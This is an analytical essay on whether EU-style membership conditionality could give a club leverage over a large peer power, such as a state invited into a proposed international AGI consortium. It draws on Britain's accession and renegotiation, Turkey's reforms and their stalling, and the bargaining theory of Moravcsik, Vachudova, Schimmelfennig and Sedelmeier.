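# Whether membership conditionality can work on a large peer power

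## What conditional membership is, and what makes an applicant a peer

Under membership conditionality, an organisation admits applicants only after they meet set requirements. The European Union (EU) is the usual example. In 2004 and 2007 it admitted twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist. To join, they had to adopt the Union's whole body of law and meet its standards on democracy, the rule of law and minority rights.

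The Union probably caused a good deal of that change. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) report in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* that the Union had only limited, selective influence on the formerly communist applicants before it offered them membership, and that its entry conditions became the main driver of change afterwards. Judith Kelley found in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) that membership conditions became more necessary as domestic opposition to a change grew, and that they still worked surprisingly well.

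Most of the twelve were small, and they needed the Union more than it needed them. Political scientists call this asymmetrical interdependence. Both sides gain from a deal, but the side that needs it more concedes more. It is much less clear whether the method gives a club (any organisation that can withhold its benefits from non-members) the same leverage over a peer power. A peer power is a state with enough capacity in the relevant area to build a workable substitute for what the club offers. Leverage is the ability to get changes that the applicant would not otherwise make.

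People who plan international AI projects have a practical reason to ask. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, proposes a US-led consortium to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. China would not be a founder, but the plan encourages it to join under the consortium's rules, and threatens countries that stay out and keep training frontier models with the loss of AI-related trade. Nobody has set up such a consortium. A looser club does exist: Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the AI supply chain, launched in December 2025, and EU ambassadors authorised the Union to sign its declaration in June 2026, according to The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*

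### How a state joins the EU

The modern rules date from a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. There the European Council (1993), which brings together the leaders of the member states, promised membership to any associated country in Central and Eastern Europe that wanted it and could meet the conditions. The conditions, since known as the Copenhagen criteria, were these:

- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities
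- a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union

The leaders added a consideration, the Union's capacity to absorb new members without losing momentum, which no applicant can ensure by its own efforts. It mattered little for Estonia or Slovenia but matters a lot for a big applicant.

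The obligations of membership consist mainly of the acquis, the whole body of EU law. *Access Before Accession* (Lehne, Nechev and Grieveson, 2025) puts its length at well over 100,000 pages. For negotiation, the Union divides it into chapters, such as public procurement or the environment. The European Commission, the Union's executive, first screens the applicant's law and administration against 33 of these chapters to see how far they fall short. Member governments then set benchmarks that the applicant must meet before a chapter can close, and sometimes before it can open. The word "negotiation" is slightly misleading, because the two sides can agree on transitional periods but the applicant has no say over the content of the rules.

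Each member government can veto an application at nearly every step. According to the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*, talks cannot begin until every government agrees on a framework for them, and no chapter of the talks closes until every government is satisfied. The accession treaty needs the support of the Council (where the governments sit), the Commission and the European Parliament. The applicant and every member state must then ratify it, by parliamentary vote or referendum. One government can therefore stop an applicant for reasons that have little to do with the criteria. For example, Greece blocked the start of talks with Macedonia from 2009 because of a dispute over the country's name.

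Benefits arrive in very uneven steps. An applicant may get trade concessions and some aid early on. Once it has signed the accession treaty, it can speak but not vote in EU bodies. Nearly everything else comes on the day of entry, including structural funds many times larger than the aid it received as a candidate. Lehne and colleagues think this back-loading weakens the method, because the wait now outlasts the careers of most politicians who would have to push the reforms through. They want the Union to open parts of its single market earlier. This is close to what others call staged accession, in which an applicant enters in steps and receives some benefits at each step in return for some compliance.

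In October 2026, the European Commission proposed giving candidate countries access to parts of the single market as they reform, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes gradual integration for candidate countries*. Candidates could lose that access if they backslid. Some intermediate decisions, such as opening groups of chapters, would need only a qualified majority of governments, but final admission would still need the approval of all of them. The Danish newspaper B.T. reports in *EU-Kommissionen vil give kandidatlande gradvis adgang til EU-goder* (2026) that the Commission plans to negotiate the details with candidates in the first quarter of 2027.

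Some countries are still advancing through the EU's older accession process. By November 2026, Montenegro had provisionally closed 21 negotiating chapters and could close the rest by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026), which draws on the Commission's annual review. Turkey's talks opened in 2005 and have been stalled since 2018.

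### Three meanings of "large"

An applicant can be large in at least three senses. Turkey, the obvious source of evidence about large applicants, was large in only some of them.

In one sense, an applicant is a peer if it is large relative to the club. In 2009 Turkey's output was €440 billion, a little under 4 per cent of the €11,791 billion produced by the 27 countries then in the Union, according to Diploweb's *EU. Which Turkish Candidature ?* Turkey was ahead of Poland (€310 billion), which the Union had admitted five years earlier, but not by a wide margin. The Egmont Institute (2013) notes that Turkey was more populous than any earlier candidate, as well as poorer. Its output and population are both far larger than those of the Western Balkans, whose combined economies come to about a hundredth of the Union's.

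"Large" can also be shorthand for low dependence on the club, for which trade gives a rough measure. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier cite figures from around 2016:

| | EU share of the applicant's trade | Applicant's share of the EU's external trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Balkans | almost 75% | about 1% of imports, 1.5% of exports |
| Turkey | more than 40% | a little over 4% |

Turkey depended on the Union less than the Balkan states did, but the relationship was still lopsided. A country does not have to be large to have low dependence. Norway was negotiating entry in 1993 alongside Austria, Finland and Sweden, but its voters then rejected membership, and it kept its access to the single market through a separate agreement.

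For an AI consortium, the most important sense of "peer" is an applicant that can build a substitute for what the club offers. A country might be able to do this in one field but not another, matching the club in rocketry while being far behind it in banking. It doesn't have to equal the club, because the substitute only has to be good enough for the applicant to accept. Turkey could not build a substitute for the EU's single market, alone or with neighbours. A state that can make or buy enough compute (the processing power, mainly from advanced chips, used to train and run AI models) might well build a second frontier AI project, even if it ran some way behind the first.

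Unlike Turkey, which was a real applicant but not an economic peer of the European Union, Russia in the 1990s was offered only a partnership agreement, signed in 1994, with no prospect of membership. Russia had inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and was a peer of the United States in that respect, but its economy shrank for much of the decade and it relied on foreign loans. Neither country is a clean test of what happens when a club sets conditions for a state that could provide the club's main benefit for itself.

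### The applicant's choice as a formula

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call their account the external incentives model. It treats accession as a bargain in which a government accepts the conditions if the reward is worth more to it than the cost of meeting them. Success then depends on how large and how near the reward is, how clear the conditions are, how far the applicant believes both the promise and the threat, and how much compliance costs at home. They state the model in words. The formula below is not theirs but a simplification of it, with five quantities:

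- *p*, the chance of entry if the applicant complies
- *q*, the chance of entry if it does not
- *B*, the value of membership to the applicant
- *A*, the value of its outside option, meaning what it can get if it stays out, alone or with other partners
- *C*, the cost of complying, which the applicant pays whether or not the club then lets it in

A government that complies can expect *pB* + (1 − *p*)*A* − *C*. One that does not can expect *qB* + (1 − *q*)*A*. Subtracting the second from the first, the applicant complies when

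**(p − q) × (B − A) > C**

The first bracket is credibility. A credible promise means a high *p* and a credible threat means a low *q*, but the incentive to reform depends on the gap between them. An applicant has no reason to reform if it expects to get in whatever it does, or to be kept out whatever it does. The second bracket is how much better membership is than staying outside.

In an example with made-up numbers, a small applicant trusts the club (*p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1), values membership at 10 and has a poor outside option worth 2. Changing one thing at a time shows how the parts interact.

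| Applicant | p − q | B − A | Product | Complies if C = 4? | Complies if C = 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, trusting, few alternatives | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Better outside option (A = 7) | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | No | Yes |
| Weaker credibility (p = 0.5, q = 0.3) | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 | No | Yes |
| Both | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | No | No |

When the club's demands are hard to meet, the bargain fails if the applicant has either good alternatives to membership or little trust in the club, whereas easy demands can be agreed unless both are true. If an applicant with good alternatives and little trust refuses a difficult reform, either problem could explain the refusal, and fixing only one might have changed nothing.

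The left-hand side also has a ceiling of *B* − *A*, because the gap between *p* and *q* can never exceed 1. For the applicant with the better outside option that ceiling is 3, so it will refuse any demand for which *C* is above 3, however trustworthy the club is. The European record shows something similar. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *European Neighborhood Policy*, found that a credible offer of membership and low domestic costs were each necessary for compliance with the Union's democratic conditions, and together sufficient. Where compliance would have put a government's own hold on power at risk, *C* was above the ceiling, and the government refused even a credible offer.

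The formula does not account for time, so a reward ten years away has to enter as a smaller *B*. It also treats the government as a single decision-maker, although courts, parties and interest groups can block a reform that the government wants. Some governments welcome outside conditions because these help them push through changes they already favoured. For them, *C* is close to zero or even negative, and almost any offer is enough.

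### Where size enters

Size can move every term, and not always in the direction one would guess.

It can lower *p*, because a large new member changes the club. Schimmelfennig and Kakhishvili's *Report on EU's enlargement & neighbourhood policy toolbox* lists Turkey's size and its likely effect on the Union's decision-making and budget among the reasons for members' reluctance. The terms of Turkey's talks also required the Commission to monitor whether the Union could absorb the country. The Egmont Institute attributes this clause to some members' fear that it could not. An applicant that reads such a clause may reasonably conclude that full compliance might not be enough.

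Size can also raise *q*. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that a threat to exclude an applicant is more believable the less the club would gain from admitting it. A club that badly wants a large market, or badly wants a dangerous rival under its rules, will struggle to convince that country that it would exclude it. Being wanted also raises *p*. But suppose one applicant is so wanted that *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.7, and another is so feared that *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.05. The gap is 0.25 in both cases, and with *B* − *A* at 8 the product is only 2, so being courted and being feared can weaken conditionality by the same amount.

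Being a peer most directly affects the outside option, *A*, because a state that can build a substitute has a high *A* almost by definition. Size without that ability raises *A* less. Turkey had a big home market but still sent much of its trade to the Union. Clubs can also raise *A* themselves. If staged accession gives an applicant benefits that the club cannot take back, the applicant has those benefits whether or not it joins, and the remaining reward for joining shrinks. That is a good reason for the Commission to insist that early access be reversible.

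*B* could be larger or smaller for a large state than for a small one. A large state may gain less from the club's market or technology because it has more of its own, but it can also expect more votes and more influence over the rules once it joins.

As for *C*, a larger state may find compliance administratively easier. Turkey's governance capacity stayed above that of the Western Balkan countries still outside the Union, even as its democracy declined. The political part of *C* is harder to predict and depends partly on what the applicant expects to happen after entry. Among the newer members, Poland has lagged in applying EU law, while several smaller countries have been among the best performers. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier think this fits the argument that powerful states need to worry less about how breaking rules affects their reputation. A large applicant that expects such latitude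 will estimate *C* to be lower than the club does, and may accept conditions it does not intend to keep for long.

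## The case that leverage requires a small, dependent applicant

The most sceptical view is that the EU's method worked only because the applicants were small and dependent, and that a state without those weaknesses would refuse its terms. The political scientists Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003) set out the theory behind this view in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*. They argue that leverage depends on how much the applicant needs the deal, and that small states usually need it more. But a large applicant can need it too, as in the case of Britain, which badly wanted to join.

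### From need to concessions

The argument is that a government's bargaining power depends on how well it would do without a deal. A government that could manage nearly as well alone, or with a few partners, can walk away from a poor offer. The government that needs the agreement most gives up most on the details to secure it, because the other side knows it would be much worse off without one. In the compliance formula, this need is the gap between *B* and *A*.

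Suppose, with invented figures, that entry would raise a small applicant's income by 10 per cent and the members' income by half a per cent. The applicant would still gain from a treaty that cost it 4 per cent in lost subsidies and awkward rules, while the members would reject one that cost them 1 per cent. The applicant can therefore concede far more.

Moravcsik and Vachudova credit the idea of asymmetrical interdependence to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who brought the term into international relations theory in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). In such a relationship, the applicant gives way because membership on bad terms is still better than no membership. No one has to threaten it with sanctions or military force, and Moravcsik and Vachudova think such threats would not be credible in Europe anyway. The applicant's politicians often come home feeling that they bargained badly, when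 in fact they made concessions because their country stood to gain so much.

Small economies usually need membership most because they gain the most from a larger market. A manufacturer in Estonia, which has fewer than 1.5 million people, gains far more from free access to Germany than a German manufacturer does from free access to Estonia.

Their best illustration comes from the talks that produced the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. The Dutch foreign minister had first proposed the customs union at the centre of the treaty, and the Netherlands gained more from it per head than any other founder. It also had to make the largest concessions. Dutch politicians attacked the treaty fiercely, perhaps more than those in any of the other five countries, but the Netherlands could never realistically have rejected it. Until the end,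 France might really have refused to ratify, and it achieved almost all of its aims.

The French case suggests that bargaining power does not simply follow from economic strength. France could plausibly refuse the deal partly because its uncompetitive economy made free trade with Germany less attractive, and this weaker interest gave it bargaining power. France was also helping to write the rules of a new club. An applicant to an existing club has less to bargain over because the members have already settled the rules.

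The argument also has a gap between economic need and political concessions. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009) uses bargaining theory to show that the less dependent side does not automatically gain political influence. Trading economic benefits for political concessions has to leave both sides better off than bargaining only over how to divide the economic gains. A club could take its advantage in money, for example by paying a new member lower subsidies. It will ask for a political change only if it values the change more than the money, and the applicant will agree only if it would rather make the change than give up the money. A government that expects to lose power if it reforms its courts may prefer lower subsidies. So even a very dependent applicant may concede a lot on farm payments but almost nothing on how it is governed.

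### The applicants' size, round by round

In a longer working-paper version of the article, Moravcsik and Vachudova compare the applicants' combined output with that of the existing members in each round of enlargement.

| Round | Applicants | Combined output as a share of existing members' | Output per head relative to existing members' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | Britain, Ireland, Denmark | 20% | 79% |
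| 1981 | Greece | 2% | 48% |
| 1986 | Spain, Portugal | 7% | 42% |
| 1995 | Sweden, Finland, Austria | 8% | 115% |
| Eastern, five front-runners | Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic, Slovenia, Estonia | 3% | 20% |
| Eastern, all twelve | The five above plus Slovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Cyprus | 5% | 14% |

The eastern applicants were therefore about as large relative to the Union as Mexico was relative to the United States, and they accepted terms that reflected their size. They had to adopt the whole acquis and meet standards on the treatment of ethnic minorities that the existing members had never set for themselves. The Union capped its payments to them at 4 per cent of their output, gave their farmers lower subsidies than earlier entrants had received, and made their citizens wait up to seven years for the right to work anywhere in the Union. It could also turn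 any one of them away without losing much. In *Bargaining Among Unequals* (2002), Moravcsik and Vachudova expected the Union to exclude Slovakia if Slovaks elected a nationalist government that autumn.

Applicants in the earlier rounds gave way too. They made demands based on their particular circumstances, and the members got them to drop these one by one. Ireland, Denmark, Greece and Spain accepted farm arrangements that suited them poorly. Sweden, Finland and Austria were richer per head than the members and at first wanted better market access without the full set of obligations, but they eventually accepted full membership, so evidently even a wealthy applicant can need to join.

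The table is limited as evidence about size, though. It includes only states that joined, so it omits Norway, which twice negotiated terms and then stayed out. Its figures also go no higher than 20 per cent. No applicant of even half the club's size has ever gone through the process, so the table cannot show whether the pattern would hold for one.

### Attraction and deliberate pressure

Need only partly explains what the eastern applicants did. *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States* (Vachudova, 2001) divides the Union's influence into two kinds. Passive leverage is the attraction of membership, including the fear of being left out while neighbours join. Active leverage is the deliberate use of conditions during accession, when the Union inspects the applicant's reforms and withholds the next step if they fall short.

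She compared six countries over the 1990s. Between 1989 and 1994 the Union had only passive leverage. All six governments could see the benefits of membership and said they wanted to join. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic reformed, largely because the former dissidents who governed them wanted reform anyway. Governments in Slovakia, Bulgaria and Romania relied on ethnic nationalism and corrupt privatisation to stay in power, and the attraction of membership did almost nothing to change their behaviour.

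From 1995 the Union added active leverage, publicly criticising governments that fell short and leaving them out of the accession talks it opened with others. Voters then removed nationalist governments in Romania in 1996, Bulgaria in 1997 and Slovakia in 1998. Vachudova thinks the Union contributed to these results by discrediting the incumbents' claim to be leading their countries west and giving moderate parties a platform to run on. The pressure worked through voters and opposition parties, and mostly did not sway the governments themselves.

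The order in which applicants complied causes some trouble for the view that weakness produces compliance. If it did, the weakest applicants should have given way first. Instead, some of the politically and economically stronger ones made the most progress, although Poland, one of the leaders, had a lower income per head in 1989 than Bulgaria or Slovakia. Dependence was clearly not sufficient for compliance, but it may have been necessary, and the strongest form of the sceptical position requires only that it was necessary.

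Her account suggests another reason the method might fail on some large states. An applicant's government can refuse conditions that its voters would accept. In Slovakia or Romania, voters could replace such a government at an election. Where the government doesn't face competitive elections, the club has to persuade the rulers themselves, who usually have the most to lose by complying.

### Which governments can resist outside pressure

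Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who study regimes that hold elections but tilt them heavily in the government's favour, reach a similar view from evidence well beyond the EU. They define Western leverage as a government's vulnerability to outside pressure to democratise. This is broader than a club's leverage over an applicant, since it covers aid cuts and diplomatic isolation as well as conditions for entry. In *Pigs, Wolves and the Evolution of Post-Soviet Competitive Authoritarianism, 1992-2005*, Way and Levitsky (2006) trace it to the following factors:

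- **The size and strength of the state and its economy.** Governments of weak states with small, aid-dependent economies, such as Georgia and Moldova, are more exposed than those of large countries with substantial military or economic power. Their examples of the latter are China, India and Russia.
- **Competing foreign-policy aims.** Where Western governments have other economic or strategic interests at stake, a ruler can present himself as the best protector of those interests and so escape pressure.
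- **Rival patrons.** Another power may supply money, arms or diplomatic cover. China and Russia have both done this for other governments, as has France for some of its former colonies.

Way and Levitsky apply these ideas to six post-Soviet states. In Georgia, and in Moldova during the 1990s, rulers with weak states faced strong Western leverage and were likely to fall. Boris Yeltsin's government in Russia also had a weak state, but Way and Levitsky attribute its survival partly to low Western leverage over a country of such strategic and economic importance. Belarus is small, but they class Western leverage over it as low because it had Russian support. That support protected Belarus as size protected Russia, which again suggests that size matters mainly because of the alternatives that come with it.

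Their scheme classifies countries better than it tests the claim about size. They count a large state as less vulnerable from the start, so Russia's low score is not independent evidence that size caused the outcome. The second factor also reflects the outsiders' willingness to press more than their ability to do so. Western governments may have had considerable influence over a Russia that relied on foreign loans, but chosen not to use it because they wanted Yeltsin to stay in office. If so, the threat lacked credibility, which is a different problem from Russia not being dependent enough and might have a different remedy.

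Levitsky and Way (2005) found in *International Linkage and Democratization* that pressure and conditionality alone were rarely enough to democratise an authoritarian state. Dense ties of trade, travel, education and organisation with the West, which they call linkage, contributed more consistently. Way and Levitsky's *Linkage, Leverage, and the Post-Communist Divide* uses both linkage and leverage to help explain why Central and South-eastern Europe became relatively democratic while most of the former Soviet Union did not. The EU's eastern applicants had strong ties to the West as well as small economies, so some of the apparent effect of dependence may be due to those ties.

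### How Britain got in

Britain is the hardest case for the claim that leverage needs a small applicant. It accounted for most of the 20 per cent in the first row of the table, and its economy was comparable to those of the largest members. It also had alternatives to membership. It traded with the Commonwealth, and in 1960 it joined six other countries in setting up the European Free Trade Association, a looser trading bloc intended as a substitute for the EEC. Britain found this substitute inadequate and applied to join the EEC the next year.

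French president Charles de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application in January 1963 and blocked a second one in 1967. He argued that Britain's economy and its ties to the United States and the Commonwealth made it unsuitable. Neither veto came with a list of reforms that would have guaranteed entry, so these were not failures of conditionality in the usual sense. Britain had no way to earn admission while de Gaulle was in office. Talks resumed only on 30 June 1970, according to *The United Kingdom's accession to the European Communities* from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration.

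The six members had used the interval to build the common agricultural policy, which supported farm prices and took up most of the Community's budget. De Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, would not allow talks with Britain to begin until the members had permanently settled how to pay for it. Gresham College's *Entry into the European Community, 1971-73* explains that France, with its large farm sector, would be a leading beneficiary and that Britain would become the second-largest net contributor after Germany. The members settled the most expensive rule while Britain, the large applicant, was still outside and had no vote on it.

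Edward Heath's Conservative government accepted that it could not rewrite the Treaty of Rome or the farm policy, and negotiated mainly over the transition. According to CVCE's *Negotiations with the United Kingdom*, Britain agreed to favour food from other members over cheaper imports from elsewhere, and to pay a share of the Community budget that would rise in stages to 19 per cent. France also pressed Britain to end sterling's role as an international reserve currency. Britain joined on 1 January 1973.

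So far, the British case supports Moravcsik and Vachudova's theory and counts against the cruder claim about size. A large country accepted rules it disliked because it wanted membership more than the members wanted it, even though they had refused it twice and it already had a working substitute. But Britain accepted much less intrusive conditions than the eastern applicants did thirty years later. It was an established democracy with a market economy, and nobody asked it to change how it was governed. The case shows that a club can get a large applicant to accept very unwelcome terms, but it is weaker evidence that a club could make one reform its political system.

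### How Britain reopened the terms

The terms lasted about a year before Harold Wilson's Labour Party, which had promised to renegotiate them and put the result to the voters, took office in March 1974. *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum* (Miller, 2015), a briefing for the House of Commons, describes the process. Labour wanted major changes to the farm policy, a fairer budget, better access for Commonwealth producers, and guarantees that Parliament would keep the powers it needed over regional, industrial and tax policy. It also wanted no commitment to a monetary union that would raise unemployment.

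On 1 April the foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told the other governments that Britain was already the second-largest net contributor while paying only 8.5 per cent of the budget under the transitional terms. He said it would soon be paying over 19 per cent, although its likely share of the Community's output was 16.5 per cent. If the talks failed, the government would consult the British people on whether to negotiate a withdrawal. Britain had not been able to make that threat as an applicant, when walking away would have left the Community as it was. Now that it was a large member, its departure would take away its budget payments and damage the Community's standing.

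At summits in Paris in December 1974 and Dublin in March 1975, the other members agreed to the following:

- a regional policy that would send money to poorer areas, including parts of Britain
- a mechanism to correct budget contributions that were out of line with a country's output
- continued access to the British market for New Zealand dairy products

The House of Commons approved the result of the renegotiation by 398 votes to 172 (CVCE, *White paper on the outcomes of the renegotiation of the initial conditions*, 1975). The referendum on 5 June 1975 followed nearly a year of renegotiation (Mourlon-Druol, *The UK's EU Vote*, 2015), and 67 per cent voted to stay.

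Moravcsik and Vachudova see the regional fund as a payment to Britain. They argue that France and Germany set it up because they feared a British "no" would embarrass the whole Community and trigger a wider renegotiation. They cite Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, who called regional policy a bribe covered only by "swimming trunks with 'regional policy' written on them". They probably overstate the renegotiation's role, since the members had promised a regional fund in October 1972, before Britain joined. Britain's threat may have made the fund more urgent without being the reason for it.

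The budget mechanism turned out to be worth very little, and Britain remained a large net contributor. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, reopened the question and pursued it for five years. By then the Community was running short of money and needed to raise the ceiling on its revenue from value added tax. That required every member's consent, which Britain withheld. At Fontainebleau in June 1984 the leaders agreed to a higher ceiling and a permanent British rebate, worth roughly two-thirds of the gap between what Britain paid in and what it got back. Britain kept the rebate until it left the Union in 2020.

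Britain shows that a club can make a large state accept its terms, but also that the state may reopen them once inside. It is more useful to distinguish the terms Britain changed from those it did not. In 1975 Labour got help with the budget and access for New Zealand butter, but the treaty stayed as it was, and the farm policy that Labour had called a threat to world trade in food survived largely intact. Moravcsik and Vachudova describe most EU policies as effectively irreversible because they are so deeply embedded in the members' laws and societies. Budget payments, by contrast, fall due every year, so a member can dispute them every year. By the same reasoning, a club should expect more trouble from a large member over obligations that need continuing cooperation than over changes made once and built into domestic law.

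Moravcsik and Vachudova argue that membership reverses the balance of bargaining power between the club's core and its newcomers, whatever their size. Treaty changes need unanimity, and richer members usually want them most, so a reluctant newcomer's consent is valuable. Greece, Spain, Portugal and Ireland all used this leverage to obtain money. Some of the southern members threatened to block the treaties that completed the single market and created the euro, and at their peak the resulting funds were worth 8 per cent of Portugal's output. Moravcsik and Vachudova expected the eastern members to bargain the same way after 2004.

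The club loses its best threat once a country joins, because expelling a member is far less credible than refusing to admit one. Vachudova writes in *EU Leverage and National Interests in the Balkans* that one of the main lessons the Union drew from its eastern enlargement was that leverage works well only before accession. She thinks membership had some restraining effect on Hungary and Romania when their governments turned against liberal democracy. But both were net recipients of EU money, which the Union could still withhold. Britain, by contrast, was a net contributor, so the other members had to worry about losing its payments.

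## The case that credibility matters more than size: Turkey

A large applicant may also refuse a club's conditions because it doubts that the club will ever let it in. If that is the usual reason, a club that kept its word could get reforms from a big country much as the European Union did from Estonia. The evidence for this comes mostly from Turkey, which reformed quickly after the Union named it a candidate, then slowed down and eventually went backwards as membership came to look unlikely. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier think Turkey is the clearest case of the Union losing influence because its promise of membership became less credible.

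Turkey was about as large when it reformed as when it stopped reforming, so size alone cannot explain the change. Size may still have mattered indirectly, if the members weakened their promise of membership once they looked harder at what admitting such a large country would involve.

### What Turkey changed between 1999 and 2004

Turkey applied to join in 1987 and entered a customs union with the EU at the end of 1995. In December 1997 EU leaders left Turkey off their list of candidates, and Turkey broke off political talks. The leaders made Turkey a candidate at Helsinki in December 1999. *Revisiting the Role of Credible EU Membership Conditionality for EU Compliance* (Saatçioğlu, 2011) dates the first credible offer of membership to Helsinki. In December 2002 the leaders made a more precise promise to open accession talks "without delay" if they found two years later that Turkey met the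 political criteria.

Turkey passed most of the reforms between those two summits and the end of 2004. In October 2001 parliament made 34 amendments to the constitution, which dated from a period of military rule. From February 2002 it also passed "harmonisation packages", each changing many laws at once to bring them closer to European standards. The first three passed under a three-party coalition led by Bülent Ecevit, and six more under the Justice and Development Party (AKP), a conservative party with Islamist roots that won the election of November 2002.

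Parliament abolished the death penalty in stages. The 2001 amendments restricted it to terrorism and to crimes committed in wartime or under imminent threat of war. In August 2002 parliament abolished it for terrorism, which spared Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed Kurdish group. In May 2004 parliament removed the remaining references to the death penalty from the constitution.

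The August 2002 package also legalised broadcasting in Kurdish and private courses teaching the language. A July 2003 package repealed an article of the anti-terrorism law that had criminalised separatist propaganda even when it did not call for violence. Parliament also stopped courts from suspending sentences for torture and allowed retrials after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey.

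The deepest changes were to the military's political role. Generals had exercised much of their political power through the National Security Council, whose views the constitution required the cabinet to prioritize. The 2001 amendments gave civilians a majority on the council and made its decisions advisory. In the summer of 2003 parliament removed the executive powers of the council's secretariat and allowed a civilian to run it, and the first civilian took over in 2004. The constitutional changes of May 2004 let state auditors examine military property, removed the army's seat on the board that supervised universities, and abolished the State Security Courts, which had tried political offences. Special criminal courts then took over much of the abolished courts' work, so some of these changes had less effect in practice than the legal texts suggested.

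Membership became credible in 1999, but other conditions changed around the same time. Turkish agents captured Öcalan that February, and the PKK announced a ceasefire later in the year, which made concessions to Kurds less risky for politicians. A financial crisis in 2001 made ties to Europe more valuable. The AKP had its own reason to weaken the army, which in 1997 had forced out a government led by the AKP founders' former party. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier themselves credit the early reforms to outside incentives combined with lower political risk at home.

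Better evidence that the incentives worked comes from the Ecevit coalition, which had no such quarrel with the army. One of its three parties, the far-right Nationalist Action Party, wanted Öcalan hanged and voted against abolishing the death penalty in 2002, but the measure passed with opposition votes. Parliament probably would not have taken up such a divisive measure, days after calling an early election, without the prospect of an EU decision.

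### How the promise weakened

In October 2004 the Commission recommended opening talks, but it also published a paper on what Turkish membership would mean for the Union. According to Saatçioğlu, the Commission wrote there that Turkey would differ from earlier entrants because of its population, size, location, economic and military potential, culture and religion. It expected Turkey's entry to be about as big a challenge for regional aid as the whole 2004 enlargement, which brought in ten countries. It also suggested a permanent safeguard clause on the movement of Turkish workers, whereas the limits on workers from the eastern entrants had been temporary.

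The leaders agreed that December to open talks, but attached terms that no earlier candidate had faced. The talks would be "open-ended", and if Turkey could not meet all the obligations of membership, the Union would tie it to Europe by the "strongest possible bond". Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats in Germany and the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, were already arguing for a "privileged partnership" short of membership. The Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, complained that Turkey had met the criteria and "despite this Europeans are hesitating".

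Turkey's accession talks opened in October 2005. Austria and France had announced that they would hold referendums on any Turkish accession treaty, something existing members had rarely done for a newcomer. France wrote a referendum requirement into its constitution in 2005, then amended it in 2008 to let a three-fifths majority in parliament replace the vote. Turkey now might need the approval of French and Austrian voters as well as their governments, and it could not win those voters over by closing negotiating chapters.

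In December 2006 the Union froze eight chapters, and refused to close any others, because Turkey would not extend the customs union to Cyprus. Cyprus later blocked six more chapters and France five. Turkey has opened 16 chapters and provisionally closed one, on science and research.

The threat stayed believable throughout. The Union had withheld talks until Turkey passed the laws the Union asked for, which Saatçioğlu counts as an effective use of the threat. But Turkish politicians came to doubt the promise that further reform would lead to membership, so *p* in the compliance formula fell towards *q*, which was already low.

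The reward also moved further away, and the effect of that delay is hard to separate from the effect of lost credibility. Before 2005 Turkey was working towards a decision due within two years. Once talks began, the next large reward was entry itself, and the Union's leaders had ruled that talks could not finish before the Union settled its budget for the years from 2014. That condition was about the cost of admitting Turkey, much of which came from the country being both large and poor. Even a government that fully trusted the Union might have slowed its reforms when the reward was at least nine years away.

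### Turkey beside the Western Balkans

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compare Turkey and the Western Balkans with the earlier eastern applicants. The Union offered both groups the same reward, full membership without a fixed date. The threat of exclusion was about as believable as before, because Turkey and the Western Balkans still needed the Union much more than it needed them. But reform was generally harder for their governments, especially on the rule of law, and the promise of membership was less believable.

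The EU's promise of membership was weakest for Turkey. In Eurobarometer surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 per cent of respondents in the Union opposed Turkish entry, and a majority opposed it even if Turkey met the conditions. The Western Balkan countries also faced growing reluctance to enlarge, but no mainstream party objected in principle to their joining.

Macedonia, a country of about two million people, is the most useful comparison with Turkey. It began as an eager reformer, and the Commission repeatedly recommended opening membership talks, but Greece kept vetoing them. Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed from 2010, then picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a solution to its name dispute with Greece seemed possible. Meanwhile, Nikola Gruevski's government was taking control of the state for its own ends. Macedonia lost faith in the promise of membership and followed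 much the same path as Turkey despite being far smaller, which is some of the best evidence that credibility matters independently of size.

Croatia opened talks at the same time as Turkey and joined eight years later. The Union had made opening the talks conditional on Croatia's cooperation over Ante Gotovina, a general wanted for war crimes whom many Croats regarded as a hero, and the government cooperated. Near the end of the talks, Croatia arrested its former prime minister, Ivo Sanader, for corruption. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude that a near and credible reward can lead a government to comply even when doing so is very damaging politically.

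Two countries where the promise collapsed are a small sample, though, and both governments had their own reasons to avoid limits on their power. The timing also weakens the argument. The promise to Turkey weakened between 2004 and 2006, but Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier date the main retreat from EU standards to 2010 onwards, so if the lost promise caused that retreat, it took several years to do so.

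### Reforms that outlasted belief

Saatçioğlu draws the opposite lesson from those intervening years. She measured how far the AKP government complied with the Union's political conditions from 2002 to 2009, and found that it kept complying, though not fully, after it had stopped believing in the offer of membership. She argues that it did so because reform helped the party win elections and survive in office. On her account, the government did not need to believe in the offer to comply.

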